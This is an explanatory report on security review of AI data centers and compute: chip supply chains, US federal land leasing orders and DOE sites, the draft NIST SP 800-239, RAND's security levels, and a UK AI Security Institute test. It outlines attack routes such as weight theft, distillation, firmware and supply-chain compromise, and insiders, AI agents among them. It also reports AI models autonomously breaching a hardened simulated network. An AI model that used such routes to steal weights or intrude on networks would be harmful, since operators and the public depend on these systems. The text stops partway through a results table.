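# National security review and the building of AI infrastructure

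## AI computing power, the state and security review

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialized chips, and most of those chips sit in large data centers, the biggest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Governments now help build these data centers by providing land, money and permits and by making agreements with other governments, because they expect AI to matter for their economies and armed forces. They also examine the companies involved, and sometimes turn them away, because a rival state might want to own such a site, rent it, steal from it or switch it off. In these security reviews, officials look at a project, investment, supplier, customer or product, and then approve it, attach conditions or refuse it.

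### From the chip to the customer

Making an AI chip involves many companies. A designer, most often the American company Nvidia, designs the chip. A contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC, makes it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns onto silicon. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of those machines, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Other plants then join the silicon to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. This step gets less attention than the others, but it was probably the tightest constraint on production in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the four largest designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that attaches it, but only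 about 12% of the most advanced silicon.

A server maker packs the chips into racks. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and rows of large chillers outside the building release the heat.

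The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A single site can also have several tenants. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor among its users. Those tenants have their own customers, who can use the chips over a network from anywhere without possessing them, which export lawyers call remote access.

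### What a gigawatt campus is

Builders measure AI data centers by electric power because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a campus at about $30 billion per gigawatt, roughly two thirds of it for computing hardware. The sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, and many began operating in their first buildings while others were still under construction.

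News reports tend to mix two measures of power. IT power covers the computing equipment alone, while facility power adds cooling and other overhead and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Colossus 2 was the biggest known site by IT power in late November 2026, at 1,246 megawatts, ahead of the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked Colossus 2 second at the start of that month, at 946. These figures are estimates, mostly from satellite pictures and permits, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Such errors are far too small to explain the growth in the record for a single site, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

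### Training a model and running it

Training creates a model by using thousands of chips to process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a single chatbot answer at some 10<sup>14</sup>. On those figures, one training run takes as much computation as a trillion answers, or about a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to serving users.

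The smallest workable installation matters more to a security reviewer than total computing power. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a handful to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied the weights of such a model could run the model without the data center that trained it.

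Training is harder to move than inference. It requires thousands of chips to work in sync, and in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) rates it the least portable kind of AI work. An operator can more easily copy a running model to a second site. Refusing approval for one location may therefore stop a training project but only force a chatbot to run elsewhere.

Existing rules on compute mostly concern training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that developers can now gain extra ability at the inference stage by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. It is unclear how much this weakens the rules. Barnett points out that if a dangerous amount of such reasoning needs a lot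 of compute, it will have to run in large clusters, which are the easiest to monitor.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Compute governance means using control over chips, data centers and cloud services to influence who can develop and use AI. The standard version of the idea comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it can be detected, withheld and counted, and because few companies supply it.

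Large-scale AI training sites can be detected because they need thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a cooling plant visible to satellites. An owner could hide a site underground or inside a factory, though at some expense. A bigger limitation is that satellite images of a data center do not show what its chips are computing, or for whom.

A chip is a physical object, so a state or company that holds it can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Published software can't be withheld in this way. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

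Computing power is simple to count in principle, because chips have known speeds that officials can add up and use to set legal thresholds. In practice, officials rely on what companies tell them. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking reported training compute. The American reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when a new administration revoked the order behind it.

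When supply is concentrated, a state has only a few points to watch. Concentration is also the property most open to change, since it depends on which companies lead the industry. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both released products made with 2-nanometer technology, the newest generation of manufacturing, in early 2026, before TSMC did. Those products were a laptop processor and a phone chip, so TSMC's dominance in AI chips has not yet weakened much. ASML still has no rival in EUV machines.

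Barnett judges that the supply chain remains extremely concentrated and that a fairly small number of large sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing performance. Better algorithms threaten efforts to control AI through these sites because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Published estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today would take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Given this range, nobody can say with confidence how long large campuses will remain the place where control is possible.

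Sastry and colleagues themselves list several objections of a different kind. Monitoring compute can expose private data and trade secrets, and licensing it can entrench the biggest firms. Withholding chips from a country also gives it a reason to make its own. Critics of the American controls on chip exports to China say this has already happened, while defenders reply that China was working toward independence in chipmaking long before the controls.

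### The roles a state can take

A government can be a data center's landowner, financier, owner, licensor or customer, and it often fills several of these roles at once. Each role gives it a different kind of influence.

As a landowner, a state can write security terms into the lease, and they bind for as long as the lease runs. As a funder, whether through grants, loans or tax relief, it has the most influence before the money goes out. As an owner of computers, it decides directly who can use them, as with the EU's public supercomputers and Britain's AI Research Resource. As a licensor, it grants or refuses permission, and its influence can extend far beyond its territory because it may control the export of chips to a project even if it hosts no part of that project. As a customer, it can set conditions for the services it buys, but a supplier may offer government a separate, stricter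 product and change nothing else.

A state can pay for a data center and still depend on foreign companies or governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that domestic governments often sponsored them. Yet 537 of the projects involved a foreign company or government as owner, operator, sponsor or hardware supplier. Measured by value, 93% of the projects designated for AI involved American companies, while the US government directly sponsored fewer than 1% of projects. Similarly, Britain hosts a good deal of computing capacity, but overseas companies own or control much of it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (July 2026).

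### Five questions for a review

The United States has no single set of security rules for data centers. The law firm survey Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes separate regimes for foreign investment, chip exports, equipment suppliers and sensitive data. Other governments divide the work differently. Whatever the procedure, a reviewer can ask five questions about a project:

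1. Who owns it? Investors and lenders count here as well as the name on the deed, since a minority stake can bring a board seat or a look at the plans.
2. Who supplied it? Besides chips, this covers network gear, power equipment, cooling controls and software.
3. Who uses it? The answer has to include the tenants' own customers.
4. How well is it protected? Guards, staff vetting and network defenses all bear on whether someone could steal model weights or damage the site.
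5. Who can change or command it from afar? This means anyone able to send an update, alter a setting or shut something down over a network.

A hypothetical one-gigawatt data center campus on public land costs $30 billion. A foreign fund provides $10 billion, the chips are American, and an AI company from a third country plans to rent half the capacity.

Ownership comes up first, when the developer signs the fund. Problems are easy to fix at that point because the fund can accept a passive stake or drop out before construction starts. Morgan Lewis advises clients to look for security problems this early, since those found late can disrupt the timing, the financing and the choice of vendors. The firm sells that advice, but the reasoning seems sound.

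Supply becomes the issue when the developer orders about $20 billion of computing hardware. If the chips need an export license, the exporting government will also want to know then how they will be used and protected. This may be two years before the campus has any users, so the applicant can only offer a forecast and promise to keep to it.

Protecting an AI data center starts during construction. Epoch AI notes that a gigawatt-scale site can involve thousands of workers from many firms, and that vetting them all is hard. Opening the site in stages makes the problem worse, because the first building may hold a valuable model while contractors are still working on the fourth.

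How the computing power is used becomes a concern with the first tenant and remains one, because tenants change and can resell what they rent. The operator may not be able to rely on a tenant's signed assurance. Under many US export rules, a company "knows" about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of it, so ignoring warning signs is a risk.

The issue of remote control arises when the campus is switched on, and again with every update. For example, the chiller manufacturer might keep a maintenance connection, and a foreign cloud company might hold the administrator accounts. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. The state in this example could own the land, the buildings and every chip, and still lack operational sovereignty.

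### Networked autonomous systems

The same question applies beyond data centers to networked autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that act without step-by-step human direction and stay connected to outside servers. Examples include self-driving cars, many drones, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks by themselves using other software, accounts and data.

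An engineer can learn how an ordinary pump will behave by taking it apart. An inspection of a connected car can become out of date, because the manufacturer may later change the car's software remotely. An AI agent may offer little to inspect, because the model usually runs in its provider's data center and the provider can replace it at any time. Reviewers of these products therefore have to judge the people who control them remotely, and which government could give those people orders.

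Data centers are also moving toward control by AI agents. Cruzes describes a design in which sensors continuously report on power, cooling and network traffic, AI agents decide what to adjust, and software carries out the decisions after testing them on a simulation of the site. Anyone who can alter the agents at such a site can change how it is cooled, and racks drawing 100 kilowatts each cannot run for long without coolant.

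States can control a data center campus more easily than cars, drones or AI agents. A gigawatt site is large and has a known address, so officials can attach conditions to its lease or chips and return to check compliance. Cars and drones are numerous and widely dispersed, and anyone with a program's files can copy it. Regulators therefore tend to make decisions about the maker, component or software before it goes on sale, as the US Commerce Department can under its rules on information and communications technology linked to foreign adversaries (the ICTS rules).

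## AI data centers on US government land

In 2025 two American presidents signed executive orders offering federal land to companies for AI data centers. Joe Biden signed the first, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, six days before leaving office. Donald Trump revoked it on July 23 and replaced it with the *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Both presidents presented building data centers as a matter of national security, but their orders set very different security requirements for companies using the land.

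### What the two orders offered and required

Biden's order required the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three suitable sites, hold a competition and announce any winners by the end of June 2025. The winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026 and to reach full operation by the end of 2027. They could own what they built, but they had to pay for everything, including market rent, environmental reviews and new power lines. They also had to bring enough new clean power to match their data centers' consumption hour by hour.

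The security terms would have gone into the lease. Under them, a company had to:

- follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which would cover everything on the site, including model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, so that its staff could help test models built or run there for national security risks;
- report who was financing the buildings and the models, and limit the role of anyone to whom either Secretary objected on security grounds;
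- offer the government its models for national security work, at market rates or better;
- buy a share of its most advanced chips from American factories, or have a plan to qualify such chips for use.

Officials could soften these terms somewhat if they thought the public interest required it. As written, the terms dealt directly with owners, suppliers and security but were weaker on users. A developer had to describe the AI training it planned, but it also had to plan to rent spare capacity to startups on equal terms, which would have added many more customers to check.

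Trump's order offers developers more support and drops the clean power requirement. It applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the factories and power plants that supply them. The Commerce Department may support qualifying projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or promises to buy their output. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger the environmental study that US law requires for major federal actions. Projects can also get a published federal permitting schedule.

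The order's only security condition on the use of land applies to military bases, where leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations." It sets no security terms for Energy Department land, where most of the activity has been. Agencies must provide the financial support in a way consistent with national security, but the order includes no further detail.

Despite that omission, the Energy Department can still demand background checks or a list of investors, because as landlord it can set lease conditions without a presidential order. NIST has since drafted security guidance for AI data centers that a lease could cite. But the department now has to choose to set such conditions, while the president is pressing it to build quickly.

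### Choosing the sites and the developers

In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites as candidates for AI data centers. In July it picked four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It then asked companies for proposals. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) covered the requests for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River. The request for Paducah followed in November.

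The competitions had mixed results. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy offered two parcels: 95 acres near the national laboratory and 150 acres that include part of a former bomb-fuel plant. Companies sent proposals by the December 2025 deadline, but by August 2026 the department was turning them down for the time being, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. An official said the department wanted to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky, and gave no other reason.

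Savannah River belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In July 2026, NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own generation, which would run on natural gas at first and nuclear power later (NNSA 2026). The choice gave Amentum no right to the land. Any agreement still has to pass "safety and security evaluations," which NNSA did not describe.

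The plan for Paducah is larger. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will build gas plants and batteries to supply it. Private investors are expected to provide more than $100 billion. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement.

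The biggest project is planned for the former Portsmouth uranium plant near Piketon, Ohio. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* notes that the site was on the list of 16, but the department did not pick it in July 2025. Instead, the Trump administration announced a data center there in February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan. The developer, SB Energy, is a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank and plans to build 10 gigawatts of data centers, about eight times the power of the largest known site in late 2026. In a March fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) credited the trade deal with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas plants to power them.

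Biden's terms would have required a project like this to report where its money came from. Besides SoftBank and the Japanese funding, Nvidia is investing in SB Energy while supplying the chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, a financial newsletter that works from company filings, puts Nvidia's guarantee of the tenant's obligations at up to $105 billion. None of this suggests a security problem, since Japan is a close ally and Nvidia is American, but it shows how many parties can acquire an interest in a campus before construction begins.

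The security requirements in the leases are mostly unknown. The department's announcements for Portsmouth and Paducah describe promises about electricity prices, jobs and cleanup in some detail, but contain nothing on protecting model weights, vetting staff or screening customers. The leases may be stricter, but they may not exist yet. The March fact sheet described the department as "leasing" the Portsmouth land, but in August the official whom Pounds interviewed said the department was still working to complete and sign the leases for both sites.

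### What had been built by late 2026

Officials broke ground at Portsmouth on March 20, 2026. Two months later SB Energy applied to Ohio for permission to build a 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, most of it farmland next to the federal site. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that, when asked whether the company now planned two complexes, a spokesperson said there would be one on both federal and private land. SB Energy had not settled how much would go on each.

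The federal site would be free of property tax, but a builder might prefer the farmland because workers at the federal site are still removing radioactive contamination and expect to continue into the 2030s. At Paducah, the department has projected that cleanup will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

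In August OpenAI agreed to lease about eight of the ten gigawatts for 20 years. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, could not establish whether any of OpenAI's buildings would stand on government property. If they stand on the farmland, the Energy Department will not be their landlord, and its lease terms will not apply to them. The permits that SB Energy needs there concern streams and wetlands.

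Even those permits have taken time. In September federal officials said an Army Corps of Engineers permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project to avoid a cultural site. By mid-November the company had cut the area in its application to less than 500 acres (Forster 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). It was starting to grade a small area and hoped to start building the first 800 megawatts before the end of the year, with computing capacity arriving from 2028. Satellite images from the two weeks to November 10 show cleared ground near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

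Builders at the most advanced project had cleared some land eight months after the ceremony and almost two years after the first executive order. The power supply was further behind. According to the same newsletter, SB Energy told investors in November that the gas plants were "not yet financed or constructed" and that it had signed no agreement with any government about paying for them.

### A defense law for the power grid

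The administration has tried to address the power shortage with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry toward defense needs. Section 303 allows the government to buy goods, promise to buy them or help pay for new production when companies would not otherwise supply something essential to defense in time. The president normally has to make a written finding, called a determination, first.

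Trump issued two such determinations for electricity in April 2026. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) summarizes both. In the first, Trump found that the strained power grid was a growing threat to national defense and that grid equipment and its supply chains were essential to defense. In the second, he found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding back large energy projects that defense requires. A determination makes federal funding possible, but it does not itself grant permits or build transformers, and it does not require anyone to examine a supplier's ownership. Both determinations used national security as a reason to build faster, rather than to pause projects for review.

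Sofi thinks the determinations leave out the political problem of who pays if the expected data centers never arrive. Much of the evidence comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM buys power capacity up to three years ahead, so customers can start paying for a data center long before it opens. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centers added about $6.5 billion to the $16.4 billion total of one recent auction, with $6.2 billion of that coming from data centers that were still only forecasts. The calculation holds the supply of power nearly fixed, so it doesn't prove that data centers alone caused the high prices. Still, sums of that size help explain why New York's governor paused new hyperscale data centers less than three months after the determinations. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale market and states oversee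 most retail bills, so neither can settle the whole dispute.

The other side also has a defense argument, because arms factories and AI companies could compete for the same electricity in a war. PJM's region has 55% of American titanium capacity and 31% of steel capacity, and companies plan data centers there that would draw power equal to about 30% of the region's 2025 summer peak demand.

### The Genesis Mission

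Besides land, the Energy Department has scientific data and supercomputers that AI companies want. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to connect the computers and data of the department's 17 national laboratories in a single platform for AI research. Scientists and private partners are meant to use the platform to train models on scientific data and then have AI agents plan experiments and analyze the results. Trump's order requires the department to vet outside users and set cybersecurity rules for them. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the two dozen organizations that signed up in December.

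The mission extended existing partnerships between AI developers and the national laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains what each side gets from them. AI developers are running short of good training data. The laboratories have decades of it in their archives and can produce more by simulating things such as nuclear reactions or the aging of materials. In return, the laboratories get the best commercial models, which they can use to look for faults in the nuclear stockpile or detect intruders on their networks. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on a supercomputer called Venado.

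CSIS worries mainly about the laboratories' more open systems. The laboratories keep classified weapons work on closed networks, but they often use the more open systems to train models, prepare data and work with partners. A spy who broke into one of these systems to steal a company's model might also learn something about nuclear work. A spy could also bypass the laboratory and attack the partner with the weakest defenses. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has attacked other targets this way, using stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts.

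A second worry is that if intruders who wanted only commercial secrets were found near nuclear systems, American officials might think they were preparing an attack on the arsenal and respond accordingly. CSIS adds that the risk of this mistake might also deter some intruders. The paper cites no break-in through a laboratory partnership, so these scenarios are plausible but hypothetical. Its fairly modest remedies are to verify the identity of everyone who joins the shared platform and to keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

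### Are government sites faster and safer?

Building AI data centers on federal land could both keep them in the United States and make them more secure, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Energy Department. Its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) argues that slow permits and scarce power push companies to build abroad, and that quicker reviews on federal land would keep them at home. It also argues that data centers are becoming prime targets for theft and sabotage, and that the department could use its sites to develop protection well beyond ordinary commercial standards.

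The speed of these projects has been unimpressive so far. If Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts open in 2028, they could fall within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for commercial campuses, but nothing suggests they will be early. Biden's target of full operation by the end of 2027 is out of reach. Paducah's 2031 date is for the whole campus, so some of it may open sooner.

The old plants' one real advantage is their connection to the grid. According to SB Energy's filings, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, local power lines have spare capacity partly because the uranium plant closed. But a data center on a neighboring farm can use the same lines, and the fast-track federal permits also cover private land. A developer can therefore get most of the speed without signing a federal lease, which is where the extra security would have to come from.

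A fence and armed guards would make it harder to walk into a data center or blow it up, but they would do little against a thief who came in over the network or worked at the site. The projects will also bring in many workers. The Energy Department expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah, and OpenAI has forecast 35,000 at Portsmouth over six years. The department has more experience than any property company at screening people for access, which is an argument for shared sites, but this helps only if the lease lets the department screen the tenant's staff and contractors.

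Critics say that shared sites put commercial workers and networks close to sensitive government work. The seriousness of this risk depends on the site. Paducah's uranium plant closed in 2013, but Savannah River still processes tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons, so thousands of extra workers and a privately run network there would need much more careful separation. At either site, a data center can stand beside a government facility without any connection to its computers, while a partner in the Genesis Mission can reach a laboratory's data from across the country. CSIS's warnings about mixed networks therefore apply more to the laboratory partnerships than to the leased land. The Energy Department could answer much of the criticism of the land deals by requiring separate entrances, separate networks and background checks before it signs leases.

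## The draft US security standard for AI data centers

A government that leases out sites for AI data centers and wants them to be secure has to define "secure" in the lease. Biden's lease terms referred to technical standards for AI sites, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new ones. NIST published a first attempt, draft SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as the draft is titled, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, an older type of machine, and identifies the new threats that follow from the differences.

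The draft is groundwork for a standard, although people call it a standard. It contains an analysis and some basic recommendations, but nothing specific enough for an inspector to pass or fail a building. Tomlinson works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

### Why the existing rules fit badly

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, assesses how well the most widely used data center security standards suit a site that trains frontier models for a single owner. It finds them sound for the systems they were meant to protect, but they were written on the assumption that a defender can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a network. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between chips inside the building, too fast for ordinary inspection equipment, and often there is nowhere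 to install any.

The older standards also have no category for some of the most valuable things on the site, such as checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the partly trained model, which the operator saves regularly during a long training run so that the run can restart after a fault. Checkpoints are portable, so a thief who takes one has a copy of the model. FAI concludes that operators currently either treat an AI site like any other data center or invent their own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess.

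*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 security experts, explains why companies might not fix this on their own. A company that loses its model weights does not pay for the damage to national security or to its competitors, so it will tend to spend too little on protecting them. The report points out that security features are cheaper to build in at the start than to add later, and sometimes can't be added later. Gigawatt campuses are already under construction, which is a reason to set a standard soon.

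### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones, the same four that NIST uses for supercomputers. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract:

- The request arrives in the access zone, where a gateway checks who is asking, filters out forbidden content and picks a server.
- The server is in the computing zone, which holds the AI chips and the fast networks that join them. The model's weights sit in memory next to the chips.
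- The weights came from the data storage zone, which also keeps training data and checkpoints. If the chatbot needs to look something up, this zone may fetch documents from outside the building.
- Administrators run everything from the management zone. They install software, assign machines to jobs, keep logs and watch for intruders.

An AI data center's access zone is much more exposed than a supercomputer's. A supercomputer mostly serves scientists who log in and submit calculations, while an AI data center may take requests from the general public, and its storage systems constantly exchange data with outside companies. An AI data center may also use several kinds of chip, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, each with its own low-level software that an attacker could study.

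The size of AI data centers also makes them harder to defend. The largest are now much larger than the fastest scientific supercomputers, and at that scale some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour. A single failure can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Some defective chips keep running but produce wrong answers without triggering an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson treat this mainly as a reliability problem, but it also matters for security because sabotage could be mistaken for a defective chip.

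### How someone might attack

**Theft of weights.** A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can move a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds. Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security sites can limit the rate at which data leaves. At one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, while the site could still send out about 250 text answers of four kilobytes each second. Such a limit is workable for a chatbot but impractical for a site that has to send out video or share a training run with another campus. IAPS adds that the size of the weights makes them unusually easy to defend, since nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone, but that thieves might send them out through the management network. A rate limit would therefore have to cover that network as well as the main one.

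Rate limits also do nothing against distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of ordinary questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. The recommended defense is to log requests and look for suspicious patterns.

**Escape from a shared machine.** Operators often divide one server among several customers and use software to keep them separate. A malicious customer might get past that software and into the host machine or another customer's memory. Even without a break-in, a customer may find pieces of the previous customer's data if the operator does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs. Researchers have also shown that they can damage a model by repeatedly disturbing memory cells on a GPU until neighboring cells change value.

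Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem. The customer wants to hide its data from everyone, the developer wants to hide the weights, and the operator wants to be sure that neither is running something harmful. Guo and Tomlinson recommend both confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a protected area that even the operator cannot read, and extensive logging of what users ask and what models answer. An operator could do both by running the filters inside the protected area, but the draft does not explain how to reconcile the two.

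**Attacks on firmware.** Firmware is built-in software that runs beneath a device's operating system. Most servers contain a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart, monitor and update the machine remotely. An intruder who takes over this controller may be able to rewrite the server's startup code, and the changes can survive a complete wipe of the disks. Guo and Tomlinson rank such attacks among the most significant threats to an AI data center. FAI also worries about this controller, because the management network reaches every server and one compromise can spread across the cluster. FAI would give that network the strictest protection on the site.

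**Tampering in the supply chain.** Attackers can get in through software at least as easily as through a foreign-made component. In December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into PyTorch, a free toolkit that much of the industry uses to build models. Developers also download ready-made models and datasets, which someone may have poisoned. High demand for AI hardware adds to the risk because buyers desperate for chips can't make demands of the few companies that sell them.

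**Insiders.** An employee, contractor or administrator can abuse legitimate access to copy weights or sabotage a training run. The draft also counts AI agents with such access as insiders. Its main defense is "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions for each request, wherever it is on the network. The draft also proposes that a person approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into service. These measures limit what one malicious employee can reach, but they don't help much if that employee is responsible for the approvals.

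### What the draft leaves out

SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment. It excludes the fence, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST plans to cover in related work. The draft therefore lists supply-chain tampering and insiders as threats but leaves much of the remedy for later. An attacker who wanted to shut down a site rather than steal from it could target the coolant pumps, and following every recommendation in the draft might give the operator no added protection. The draft also does not address investors.

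NIST's standards can bind federal agencies, except for national security systems, which have their own rules. Everyone else, including private data center operators, may use this draft "on a voluntary basis."

The comment period closed on September 25, 2026. NIST normally then publishes a second draft or a final text, but even a final version of this document would be an analysis, because Guo and Tomlinson leave the guidelines to later publications. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed for stronger measures, urging the administration to make federal AI safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Their letter was about testing models, however, and binding rules on models would not by themselves protect the buildings where the weights are stored.

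### RAND's five levels

The draft also doesn't say how strong an attacker a site should be able to resist. The usual yardstick for that comes from RAND, an American research institute, which in 2024 proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level is defined by the attacker it should probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. A capable professional working alone, with a few weeks and up to about $10,000.
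3. Criminal gangs and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the best state hacking agencies.
5. The top-priority operations of those same agencies, with perhaps a thousand experts, several years and a billion dollars.

With these levels, a lease or contract can include a term such as "Level 3 by the opening date", which is specific enough for the two parties to argue about, unlike "appropriate security". Someone still has to translate the levels into controls and check that they are met, and it is hard to test security against an attacker's budget.

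In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach Level 5. It is much more optimistic in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), at least about sites that only run finished models. The paper's design for a Level 5 site uses proven technologies, and RAND believes that builders could start now. The design is less convenient, and RAND accepts that its restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

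The design splits the site into compartments connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. A question can come in through one diode and the answer can leave through another. But a one-way link can't carry the usual confirmation that a message arrived, so the system has to send extra data in case some is lost. Engineers can't log in remotely to fix a fault, and an AI agent that needs to browse the web or use a customer's software would be nearly useless.

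RAND would also keep the software small and fixed, and use formal methods (mathematical proof that a component meets its specification) for the most sensitive parts. Because any change could then invalidate a proof, the operator would have to install new models and updates slowly, and customers would often be using an older model. The operator would also give up many of the large, fast-changing software libraries that make AI chips efficient and easy to program.

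Restricting physical access would also delay repairs. At an ordinary site, a technician replaces a dead server within hours. At a Level 5 site, with hardware failing as often as Guo and Tomlinson describe, the operator would probably have to buy spare capacity and leave broken machines in place until a supervised visit. The prototypes that RAND recommends should show how much all this would slow the service.

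RAND suggests the design for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. That seems right, since an intelligence agency would accept these terms but a company with a hundred million chatbot users would not. The design also leaves a gap, because the weights come from a training cluster, and a spy who copied them there would not need to attack the Level 5 site.

### A test of the attackers

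On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published evidence that the threat is growing. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every run that finished, two OpenAI models working without human help broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had ever built.

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the office systems of a company doing sensitive research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

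| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
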